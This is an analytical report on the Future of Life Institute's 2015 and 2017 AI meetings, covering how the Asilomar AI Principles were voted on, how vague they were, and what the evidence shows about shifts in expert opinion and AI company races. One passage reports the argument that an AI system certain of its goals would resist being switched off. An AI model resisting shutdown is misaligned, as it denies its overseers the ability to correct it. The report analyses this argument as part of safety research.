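Lucas Perry of FLI began by reading dozens of reports on AI and extracting their opinions. These included long reports from Stanford University, the US government and IEEE, the world's largest organisation of technical professionals. According to Tegmark, the FLI team then held a series of long conference calls to group similar opinions and cut "redundant bureaucratic verbiage". They also added some influential opinions that people had expressed only in talks or other informal settings.

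A month before the meeting, FLI sent the list to the participants, asked for suggestions and revised it heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They reworded some, proposed new ones and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre compiled the results. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept only those that at least 90% supported. The organisers passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium so that people could endorse the whole list.

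The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he signed the principles because FLI had done something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals instead of starting from scratch.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published very few figures about the survey. Tegmark writes that some principles got more than 97% support, and that one of his favourites got 88% and was left out. Neither he nor FLI says how many statements the survey contained, how many people answered it, or how much support each of the 23 adopted principles got. It is also unclear whether the answers were anonymous.

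The 23 principles are evidence of broad agreement only if FLI put few other statements to the vote. If there were 25 statements in total, the guests agreed on almost all of them, but if there were 200, they agreed on only a small share. The final list would show at least 90% support for every principle in either case, because FLI had removed the statements with less.

### What a 90% threshold does

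If 100 people vote, 11 opponents can block a statement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the guests consider three drafts of a principle about safety testing, each more specific than the last.

| Draft | Opponents | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should cooperate on safety | 4 | 96% | Passes |
| They should cooperate by sharing their safety test results | 9 | 91% | Passes |
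| They should share the results and let outside inspectors check them before any release | 17 | 83% | Fails |

The third draft would have enough support to win almost any election by a landslide, but FLI would still have had to drop it. Each added detail gives someone a new reason to object and rarely wins anyone over. People who want outside inspectors, for example, will usually accept a promise to cooperate as better than nothing. As a result, vague wording is more likely to survive than specific wording.

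The threshold also gave each of the main groups at Asilomar a veto. In the half of the guest list counted earlier, 30% of people worked for technology companies, 20% were AI researchers at universities and non-profit institutes, and 18% came from risk organisations. If everyone voted and the other half was similar, just over a third of the company staff could have blocked any principle that threatened their business. People from risk organisations could have blocked a statement that superintelligence wasn't worth worrying about. Economists and lawyers, at 5%, were too few to block anything on their own.

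Each principle could have had 90% support without 90% of people supporting all 23. If every principle had exactly 90% support and people's objections were unrelated, only about 9 voters in 100 would agree with all of them (0.9 multiplied by itself 23 times is about 0.09). At 97% support for each, about half would. Real objections probably overlapped, so the true share was probably higher. But some of the people who signed must have endorsed a principle or two they had voted against, or there would have been very few signatures.

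The Future of Life Institute still had good reason to set a high threshold. A simple majority could have produced a list that nearly half the room disliked, and few of the sceptics would then have signed it. The institute was also open about seeking agreement, telling its newsletter readers that the groups had discussed "what basic principles we could all agree on".

### Testing three of the principles

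The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Tegmark admits that some of them sound like platitudes, but he argues that many have "real teeth". He suggests checking this by negating them and asking whether anyone believes the result.

Capability Caution, the nineteenth principle, does well on this test. It states that there is no consensus and that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has to reject that, and so does anyone as certain as Rodney Brooks, if he meant his 100% to apply beyond his own lifetime. But a researcher who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 1% can easily accept it. The wording is also one-sided, since it warns against assuming that AI will stop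 improving but not against assuming that it will improve quickly.

Dan Weld's mixed feelings about the principle fit this reading. He accepted it because, as a scientist, he opposed any unjustified assumptions, but he thought it distracted from nearer and probably bigger problems by hinting that superhuman AI was imminent. He worried about job losses, and he was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

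Roman Yampolskiy endorsed the same sentence for nearly the opposite reason. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and said people should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption, though not one about an upper limit. The two men could therefore agree on the wording but disagree about what researchers should do next.

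Vague wording wasn't always enough to get a statement adopted. "Consciousness caution", which got 88%, had the same form as Capability Caution. It noted that there was no consensus and advised against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have, or need, consciousness or feelings. It was arguably more even-handed than Capability Caution, because it warned against assuming either answer. The drafters even replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but the statement still failed, by about four votes if all 158 known guests voted. Presumably some people objected to the subject itself, however it was worded.

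According to the Importance principle, the arrival of advanced AI could be a turning point for all life on the planet, so people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Very few people would deny the first part, because "could" covers any chance above zero. The second part depends on what "commensurate" means, a word that also appears in the principle on catastrophic risks. Lin told Conn that he was unsure whether the word referred to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the two multiplied together.

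These can give very different answers. Lin's example was a catastrophe affecting everyone, with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If it killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 75 lives, which would justify a modest budget. If it also prevented the births of a million billion people in future generations, the expected loss would be ten million. Two guests could therefore vote for the same principle and disagree by a factor of more than 100,000 about how much to spend.

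This also weakens one of Tegmark's examples, his claim that anyone who thinks research on existential risk from AI is a total waste violates the principle on risks. The principle calls for effort commensurate with expected impact, so a person who thinks the expected impact is close to zero could accept it and conclude that almost no effort is warranted.

Race Avoidance is the clearest case of vague wording: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Nobody would publicly argue for cutting corners, so the principle has no teeth by Tegmark's test. Yet it may be one of the hardest to follow. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander explained that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. The principle leaves open who sets the standards and what a careful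 team should do when its rival won't cooperate. Lin thought AI researchers would first need a shared professional culture. He doubted they had one, because anyone who can write code can work in AI without a licence or degree.

Tegmark's test therefore measures whether people disagree with a principle, not how much they would have to give up to follow it. Company staff could vote for Race Avoidance without committing their employers to delay anything.

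### Was the vagueness a fault?

When Gizmodo asked about the first principle, which calls for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence", Anthony Aguirre defended its vagueness. He hoped people would interpret it in many ways, and thought it was crucial that developers consider the effects of their tools instead of just making them stronger and faster. Vagueness was reasonable for a first attempt, because researchers in 2017 didn't know how to build very advanced AI, and detailed rules for it might soon have looked silly.

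The Canadian academics Blue and Hogan were much less forgiving in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They pointed out that something undirected can be beneficial and something under control can do harm. They also noted that the privacy principle gives people rights over data they generate, but not over data that others collect about them. Lin similarly complained to Gizmodo that there had been a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values, but little about what those values were.

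Vague principles can also acquire a more specific meaning later. In March 2023 FLI quoted the Importance principle in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The quotation was accurate, but guests who voted for "commensurate care" in 2017 had not agreed to a pause.

### Why agreement on superintelligence was persuasive

The five longer-term principles refer to existential risks, systems that improve themselves, and superintelligence. The 2015 letter mentioned none of these. Tegmark believes there is "no way" the guests in Puerto Rico would have adopted such principles. He may be right, but FLI never asked them to, and most of the Asilomar guests had not been at the Puerto Rico meeting.

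Still, the result was more persuasive than a vote among risk advocates alone would have been, because the voters were so mixed. If about 18 voters in 100 came from risk organisations and all of them supported a principle, it could pass only if at least 72 of the other 82, or 88%, supported it too. Those others included company researchers, economists and some public sceptics.

The vote could also create common knowledge, because FLI announced the result to everyone and passed round a list to sign. A researcher who had assumed her colleagues found superintelligence ridiculous would have learned that at least 90% of attendees supported principles about it.

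However, she learned less than it seemed. One principle is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". Somebody who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still agree with that, because it only limits what people should do if they can build it. The vote was good evidence that the guests would accept superintelligence as a subject for serious rules, but weaker evidence that they expected anyone to build it.

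### How the guests experienced it

The drafting amused Alexander. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Watching "a bunch of geniuses" debate them reminded him of studies in which people in sensory deprivation tanks hallucinate because they have so little to perceive. His friends at other tables reported reactions from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that people at some tables nearly came to blows.

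People may have nearly fought over platitudes because, as Alexander's joke suggests, the sentences had so little content that everyone read their own concerns into them. The guests also knew that FLI might soon ask them to sign the result, and that strangers would read it as their profession's opinion. Weld's interview shows how someone could accept every word of a principle and still dislike what readers would take from it. Tegmark, who calls the discussions "thorny and sometimes contentious", was astonished by how much agreement the final survey showed.

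Many of the signatories FLI interviewed were more supportive. Francesca Rossi called the principle on aligning AI with human values "the one closest to my heart", and wanted to extend it to systems that work alongside people. Anca Dragan of Berkeley also chose that principle, saying that robots wouldn't revolt but would optimise whatever people told them to, so people had better ask for the right thing. Yoshua Bengio supported sharing AI's economic benefits because he thought people were more likely to misuse the technology in unequal and violent societies.

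FLI's article on the principles quotes nine signatories, and only three of them discuss the longer-term ones. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected AI to cause profound change even before it was "advanced". Weld had a reservation, and only Yampolskiy endorsed a longer-term principle in the way a risk advocate might have hoped. The other six talked about privacy, prosperity, human values and autonomous weapons. FLI chose the excerpts, so they don't show which principles were most popular, but they suggest that people could sign the list because they cared about a few principles and could accept the rest.

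### Counting the signatures

After the meeting, FLI put the principles online and invited anyone to sign. Gizmodo soon counted nearly 2,300 signatures, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The California Legislature's resolution supporting the principles, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), gives the highest count, with 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The sum, 5,720, matches the total FLI now shows on its website.

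The resolution describes the 3,923 as leaders in government, industry and academia. FLI calls them "other endorsers", which is safer, since its website invites any visitor to sign. The share of researchers fell from about 38% in the early count to 31% in the later one. The 1,797 researchers still outnumber the attendees by more than ten to one, so most of them had no part in the drafting and could only accept or reject the list as a whole.

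### The other Asilomar meeting

The principles' name also helped, because scientists and journalists already associated Asilomar with responsible science. GeekWire reported that the AI researchers had met where "a famous meeting to define the limits of biotech" took place in 1975. Risk advocates knew the precedent well. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a report for MIRI, Grace (2015) had examined how closely the biologists' situation resembled that of people preparing for advanced AI.

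The biologists met because of a new technique called recombinant DNA, which lets researchers join genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his Stanford colleagues proposed putting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what might escape from the laboratory, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, spent four days at Asilomar deciding how to end the moratorium. A few lawyers and journalists also attended. The organisers let the journalists listen if they published nothing until the meeting ended, a stricter rule than usual but much more open than FLI's ban in Puerto Rico.

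The biologists decided that most of the research could resume if laboratories kept the new organisms from escaping. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, using physical barriers and biological ones, such as bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted researchers to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

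Quartz noted that a biologist could look up whether a particular experiment was allowed and what equipment it required, but an AI researcher could not find this in the Asilomar Principles. It concluded that AI needed industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them.

But specific rules have problems too. A commenter on Alexander's post quoted the biologist Sydney Brenner, who later mocked the American guidelines for requiring stricter containment for DNA from more dangerous organisms. By that logic, he wrote, lion DNA would need more containment than "pussycat DNA". Another commenter replied that such caution was sensible in 1975, when biologists knew far less about what individual genes did.

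The biologists could be specific partly because they discussed so few questions. The lawyer and ethicist Alexander Capron, one of four non-scientists at the 1975 meeting, brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. They and his other guests concluded that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). FLI instead invited opinions on jobs, weapons, privacy, human dignity and superintelligence all at once, and got agreement by accepting vague answers.

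### Experts who govern themselves

In *Taking responsibility*, the historian Hurlbut (2025) calls the reputation of the 1975 Asilomar meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, not the specific rules. In earlier work, which Blue and Hogan summarise, he objected that this idea gets democracy wrong. In his view, the public should decide together what a technology is for, rather than leave that to those who stand to profit from it. When experts meet first and choose which dangers count, everyone else can only react to their conclusions.

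This criticism of both meetings is fair but hard to act on. The biologists warned about their own research and voluntarily stopped some of it before most people had heard of recombinant DNA. A public debate at that point would still have depended on them to explain the dangers. But they were also deciding how much freedom they would keep, and Berg counted it as a success that they had avoided strict regulation.

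Berg also thought scientists could govern their own research only for a limited time. In 2008 he wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominated research "it will simply be too late". By that standard FLI was late, because company staff were the largest group in the half of its guest list counted earlier in this report.

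Blue and Hogan make the same point about industry, and they rightly complain that the public had no say in the agenda. But they wrongly put attendance at more than 1,000, over six times the number of known guests, and wrongly list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although she is in the group photograph.

Biologists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of genetically modified crops, reported that this meeting was also closed, with 300 selected participants. They included social scientists, artists, journalists and campaigners, but above all researchers in biotechnology and AI. One topic was the combination of the two technologies.

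A participant who wrote about the meeting for GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, had expected people to apply the lessons of the past fifty years to the next fifty. The writer complained instead of "PR boot camps" and recalled scientists saying things like, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". Because the scientists are unnamed and the account comes from a campaigning website, it is weak evidence of what most of the 300 participants thought. The writer had hoped that scientists would take self-regulation further than they had in 1975, since the new American government was unlikely to regulate much, so the disappointment wasn't with self-regulation itself.

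## Judging whether the meetings changed opinion

Most of the guests in Puerto Rico signed a letter, and those at Asilomar approved 23 principles, but people who already agreed with FLI would have done the same. To find out whether a meeting persuaded anyone, somebody would have to ask the guests privately for their views before and after the meeting, and ask the same questions of similar people who did not attend.

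Opinion in the field was already moving, so judging the meetings' effect requires comparing guests with researchers who didn't attend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average guest puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before a meeting and 12% a year later. If researchers who didn't attend went from 5% to 10% in the same year, the meeting can account for only two of the seven percentage points.

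The fairest way to form the two groups would be to draw lots, for example by listing 120 researchers and inviting a random half. With groups of that size and evenly divided opinion, comparing answers to one yes-or-no question would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. FLI also couldn't have recruited this way, because it needed particular famous people to accept early and attract the rest. But it could have cheaply sent a short questionnaire to its guests and a few dozen of their colleagues.

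The Future of Life Institute surveyed Asilomar attendees about the draft principles before the meeting and again at the end. But it rewrote the list in between, so responses could be compared only for principles whose wording stayed the same. Neither survey covered people who weren't invited.

### What the guests said afterwards

Tegmark writes that many researchers became comfortable with the subject once they saw they had a community of peers. He was unusually well placed to notice this because he had telephoned so many of them beforehand. But researchers can become more comfortable discussing a subject without changing their beliefs about it. Selman praised the meeting in an email to Tegmark, but he had helped organise it.

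Stories like these tend to get neater over time. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing an interview with Tegmark for the 80,000 Hours podcast, trace the Puerto Rico meeting to his resolution on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about problems without trying to fix them. But the meeting began the next day, after months of planning, and Musk had already offered money. Tegmark may well have made such a resolution, but it can't have led to the conference if that date is right.

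Two other guests were just as enthusiastic about Asilomar, but neither was describing a change of mind. Patrick Lin joked to the Future of Life Institute that if Skynet wanted to travel back in time and do the most damage to AI safety, it might choose Asilomar in January 2017. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he ran, that the meeting was "an important moment in the development of AI".

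The change of mind that Scott Alexander described on Slate Star Codex was about jobs. He had thought that economists still dismissed the idea that new technology could increase unemployment, and he was surprised to find that they leaned towards accepting it. Before believing this, he compared what he had heard at Asilomar with a survey of economists whom FLI hadn't selected. Nobody has published a similar check on the guests' opinions about AI risk.

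Alexander's post also shows how a technical argument might have persuaded someone. A machine that is uncertain about human values has less reason to resist being switched off, because the person switching it off might understand them better. The technical guests thought researchers could build such a machine, but only by fundamentally rethinking reinforcement learning. Alexander called this a perfect example of Bostrom's case for starting safety research early.

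A sceptical professor could find that argument convincing without expecting superintelligence soon, since the work would take a long time. Alexander, however, was already interested in existential risk, according to his conference biography.

### Six participants over several years

Public statements by individual guests are better evidence than general praise, because we can compare what they said at different times.

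Bart Selman's opinion seems to have changed a lot. In 2009 he co-chaired a panel whose members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In 2015 he said that runaway AI was "not that big of a worry for us". By 2023 he had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He attended both meetings, but they took up about a week of the eight years between his remark and his signature.

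Anca Dragan of Berkeley signed too, but she could have held the same view in 2017 and 2023. At the time of the Asilomar meeting, she said that robots wouldn't revolt but would optimise whatever people told them to. Though this may sound sceptical, it is consistent with concern about AI, because a very capable machine could do enormous damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal. She was already helping to lead Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI before the meeting.

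Yoshua Bengio is the most important case, because he is eminent and has explained his change of mind. In 2017 he told FLI that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. He dates his alarm about losing control of AI to 2023, six years after Asilomar, and attributes it mainly to the abilities of ChatGPT and the systems that followed it. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he now thought it might be only years or a few decades away.

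Bengio has also said that he had come across the arguments earlier and hadn't taken them seriously enough, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work. This counts against the idea that three days of conversation at Asilomar persuaded him. The meeting may still have helped change his mind later, because when ChatGPT appeared he already knew the arguments and many of the people making them. But he would probably have come to know both without Asilomar.

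The three best-known sceptics at Asilomar did not follow him. When the extinction statement appeared, Yann LeCun replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. Andrew Ng said that AI would help to deal with real threats such as pandemics and climate change, so people should develop it faster. Oren Etzioni wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that human-level AI was still far off, and proposed milestones that would give people warning of it.

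Etzioni, LeCun and Bengio had all signed the 2015 letter and sat on the same Asilomar panel. They had much the same experience of the meeting and still disagreed years later, which shows that good company and good arguments were not enough to win over determined sceptics. The meeting may still have made LeCun, Ng or Etzioni friendlier towards safety research while leaving them unconvinced about extinction.

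Geoffrey Hinton provides a rough comparison, since he attended neither meeting. He, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he too said that recent systems had made him expect human-level machines much sooner. He and Bengio became alarmed in the same few months, but LeCun, who had been a guest like Bengio, did not. Three people are far too few for a proper study, but attendance clearly doesn't explain the difference between them.

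### Who signed the extinction statement

The 2023 statement allows a larger count. It is also a better test than the 2015 letter, because nobody could sign it thinking only of self-driving cars. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre verified signatories by email or personal contact, so the list should contain no fake signatures.

The table compares that list with the biographies FLI published for each meeting. The 2015 booklet covers 77 guests, and FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) covers 149. "Risk organisations" means the same as in the earlier table of guests. All signatory counts are minimums.

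| Meeting | All guests who signed | Risk organisations | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | 25 of 77 (32%) | 11 of 21 (52%) | 14 of 56 (25%) |
| Asilomar, 2017 | 49 of 149 (33%) | 14 of 27 (52%) | 35 of 122 (29%) |

Many guests attended both meetings, so the table covers 52 different signatories. Some may have signed after May 2023, because the centre has updated its list since then. The list describes two people as co-founders of xAI, which Musk launched that July.

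The last column shows that at least a quarter of the guests from outside the risk organisations later signed a statement about human extinction. Few mainstream researchers would have signed one in 2014, so this looks encouraging for FLI, but some of the signatories were already worried before the meetings. The Puerto Rico figure includes Russell, who had already warned publicly about advanced AI.

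At least a dozen of the 35 signatories in the Asilomar figure had biographies that already mentioned AI safety or a closely related concern. Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jan Leike was working on long-term safety at DeepMind. Sam Harris had given a TED talk called "Can we build AI without losing control over it?". Sam Altman's biography didn't mention the danger, but in 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Excluding such people leaves about twenty signatories whom the meeting could more plausibly have persuaded, including Peter Norvig and Guruduth Banavar.

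The count could also understate agreement. Only about half of the people from risk organisations signed the statement, though presumably most of the others were worried too. Some may have disliked the wording, never been asked to sign or avoided public statements. If other guests who agreed with the statement signed at the same rate, more than half of those at Asilomar may have agreed with it by 2023. This is a rough guess, because who was asked to sign probably depended on whom they knew.

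The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with people who didn't attend. The first 16 names on the 2015 letter allow a very small one, since all of them were prominent in AI and willing to support safety research. At least five of the nine who had gone to Puerto Rico signed in 2023, as did at least five of the seven who had not. Five of those seven attended Asilomar in 2017, but the other two, Hinton and Eric Horvitz, attended neither meeting and both signed.

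The signatures don't show that the Puerto Rico meeting had an effect, but there are too few people to rule one out.

### What researchers elsewhere thought

AI Impacts, a research project to which Katja Grace contributed, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The first three surveys asked some of the same questions. Most respondents had attended neither FLI meeting. Grace was a guest at both, and two of her co-authors on the 2016 survey, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, were at Asilomar.

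| Survey | Replies | Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Year by which machines had a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% | 5% | about 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% | about 2047 |

These surveys can't measure the effect of either meeting. The first survey took place more than a year after Puerto Rico, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The share of respondents wanting more priority for safety research rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2022, but that period included six years of rapid progress in AI as well as Asilomar. Only about one in five of the people contacted in 2016 replied, and different people answered each time.

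The survey responses are more useful as a baseline. By 2016, nearly half of the respondents already wanted society to give safety research more priority, and very few of them could have got that view from the Puerto Rico meeting. An Asilomar guest who expressed the same view was therefore not unusual.

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% across the surveys, so researchers became much keener on safety research without the typical respondent becoming more pessimistic. FLI had aimed for this sort of change, since it asked people to support some safety research whatever they thought of the danger, but the surveys don't show that FLI caused it.

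The baseline also shows how easily guest selection can produce apparent agreement. Suppose half of all researchers favour more safety work. FLI invites equal numbers from each half, but 60% of supporters accept, compared with 20% of the others. For every 100 invitations, 30 supporters and 10 others attend, so 75% of the guests are in favour before the first talk. These acceptance rates are invented. FLI also chose whom to invite, which could easily have raised the proportion of supporters further.

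If a few of the doubters then keep quiet or go along with a mildly worded proposal, the organisers will see about 90% agreement and may honestly conclude that the discussion went well. An outsider who compares that figure with the field's 50% will think the meeting persuaded people and raised agreement by 40 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Hidden sympathy and false agreement

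The meetings may have made many researchers willing to voice views they already held, more than they changed those views. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding what you really want because of social pressure "preference falsification". He used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them. Many citizens had privately disliked their governments for years, but each waited for enough others to protest first.

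Suppose, in an example like Kuran's, that ten AI researchers all privately think safety research is worthwhile. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, the fifth once four have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never speak. At the start only the first researcher speaks, because no one else will speak up after just one person has.

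Now suppose a conversation over dinner makes the second researcher slightly braver, so that he will speak openly if one other person does. He speaks, which makes two, and that is enough for the third to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are speaking openly. Public support has gone from 10% to 90%, though only one person has become braver and nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

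This fits Tegmark's remark about a community of peers and the story of the postdoc and the professor who were hiding the same research interest from each other. If he is right, FLI could have had a large and fairly quick effect with very little persuasion. A questionnaire about the chance of catastrophe would have missed this effect, because the answers would not have changed.

But people can also be wrong about each other in the opposite direction. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject something but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. A well-known study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought their fellow students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they themselves were. Students could see each other drinking but couldn't see each other's doubts.

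Something similar can happen in a lecture hall. Suppose 150 guests hear a talk calling for more AI safety research. Sixty are keen, sixty think the idea is reasonable but won't act on it, and thirty think it's a waste of money. The keen guests and mild supporters all clap, and so do twenty of the doubters, because the speaker is eminent and everyone else is clapping. Anyone looking round sees 93% of the room applauding, though only 40% are keen. A doubter may go home believing she is almost alone, even though one guest in five had doubts.

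This is probably what Alexander meant when he joked that Asilomar had created common knowledge of an agreement that might not exist. People can't know something that is false, so if there was no agreement, the guests would share a mistaken belief about each other's views. But they would behave the same way. For example, a professor who thinks her colleagues approve of AI safety research will take on a student in the field whether or not they do.

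Professors who overestimate their colleagues' support for the subject may eventually turn out to be right. If enough of them take on students because of that belief, the subject will gain papers, jobs and respectable people, and some of the colleagues will start to support it. Alexander noticed that after the applause people talked about the lucrative grants they had received. This would have made the agreement look more solid, because a researcher who spends three years on a project has committed more than one who only applauds.

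If preference falsification had led researchers to hide their sympathy, private surveys before the meetings would have shown more support than they expressed in public. If Asilomar had created pluralistic ignorance by giving a false impression of agreement, private surveys afterwards would have shown less support than the guests expected of each other. The 2016 survey fits the first possibility, since 48% support is high for a view that researchers were supposedly hiding. But Puerto Rico and the open letter may already have influenced the answers. No published survey asked the Asilomar guests to guess what the others thought.

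In the introduction to its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that this introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. If researchers still needed that reassurance six years after Asilomar, the earlier meetings hadn't made everybody comfortable talking about extinction, though they may have made it easier to talk about safety.

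### Other things that changed minds

Bostrom's 2014 book was a bestseller. People who had never met a risk advocate could read its long, careful argument alone and accept it without embarrassment. Musk had read it before he warned the public about AI in August 2014, so it may also have helped bring FLI its most generous early donor. Any guest who read it before the Puerto Rico meeting may have arrived partly persuaded.

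In March 2016, between the two meetings, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Many experts had expected this to take another decade. AlphaGo's creators came to Asilomar, where the guests discussed what the program had done since. Alexander heard that it was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries ago, and that one master would have "slapped" a student for playing one of its strategies.

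A researcher could have left Asilomar more worried about superintelligence mainly because of AlphaGo. Even if she first understood its importance while talking to somebody from DeepMind at dinner, she might have reached the same conclusion by reading about the matches at home. The mood at Asilomar presumably differed from that in Puerto Rico partly because AlphaGo's success came between the two meetings.

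Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are the best explanation for the shift in expert opinion in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The date by which researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only about one year in the previous six. Bengio and Hinton also changed their minds at this time, and both cited the new systems as a reason.

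Tegmark himself gave the technology much of the credit for changing opinion when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris a few months before ChatGPT appeared. He said that he and his colleagues had been "definitely right" to take the subject seriously, because machines had since done many things that sceptics thought they might never do. He added that many researchers in 2015 would have thought such results impossible without fundamental breakthroughs in logic-based systems, but companies had achieved them mostly by training much bigger neural networks on much more data.

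The meetings may still have contributed. FLI's grants paid researchers to think about safety before most people saw the need, and a scientist who became alarmed in 2023 could join an existing field. But the book, AlphaGo and ChatGPT reached people who had never heard of FLI, and the largest recorded change in researchers' expectations came six years after Asilomar.

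## Whether agreement changed what the participants did

The Race Avoidance principle is that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. It is the best of the 23 principles for testing whether the Asilomar agreement affected conduct, because four people at the meeting ended up leading rival AI companies. Demis Hassabis already ran DeepMind, and Sam Altman helped lead OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Elon Musk had helped found OpenAI and later started xAI. At least 90% of attendees agreed with the principle, though FLI hasn't published how these four voted.

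### Why cooperation was difficult

FLI knew it was asking a lot. Seven months after the meeting, Conn (2017) wrote in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* that money, prestige and market power gave developers plenty of incentive to race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies must each decide whether to test their systems carefully or hurry.

| What a company does | Payoff if its rival is careful | Payoff if its rival hurries |
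|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully | 3 | 0 |
| Hurries, when winning is worth a lot | 4 | 1 |
| Hurries, when winning is worth less | 2 | 1 |

When winning is worth a lot, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both then get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. When winning is worth less, a company does best by copying its rival, so careful testing is the better choice if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

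A private meeting could help in the second case by building trust between competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists high trust among five factors that make it easier for companies to develop AI responsibly. But trust doesn't help when winning is worth a lot, because a company still gains by hurrying even if it is sure its rival will be careful.

A preprint from KU Leuven and FLI makes a similar distinction, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* It separates "Trust", where both sides would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat, from "Preemption", where both race. The result depends partly on the winner's advantage and on the harm from losing control of AI, which can outweigh the value of winning.

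FLI's meetings could have affected both of those quantities. Guests who became convinced that careless development might kill everyone would see less to gain from hurrying, but if they also came to believe superintelligence was possible, they might decide that building it first was very valuable.

### The founding of OpenAI

Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk and Sutskever had been guests at the meeting. Altman is not in its group photograph, but he made the proposal that led to OpenAI.

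On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has a longer text of the email, in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so people and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world.

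A month later Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The Decoder reports that Altman suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the project was under way, and that Musk replied, "Agree on all".

These emails became public through OpenAI's blog and Musk's lawsuit, so both sides had reasons to draw attention to the ones that helped them. But Altman and Musk wrote the emails years before falling out, which makes them much better evidence of motive than anything either man has said since. They show that the founders wanted to make AI safe and to develop it before Google did. The founders saw these aims as compatible because they thought AI would be safer if they controlled it.

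Competition also affected the fundraising plans. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman intended to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Fortune (2024) reports that the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

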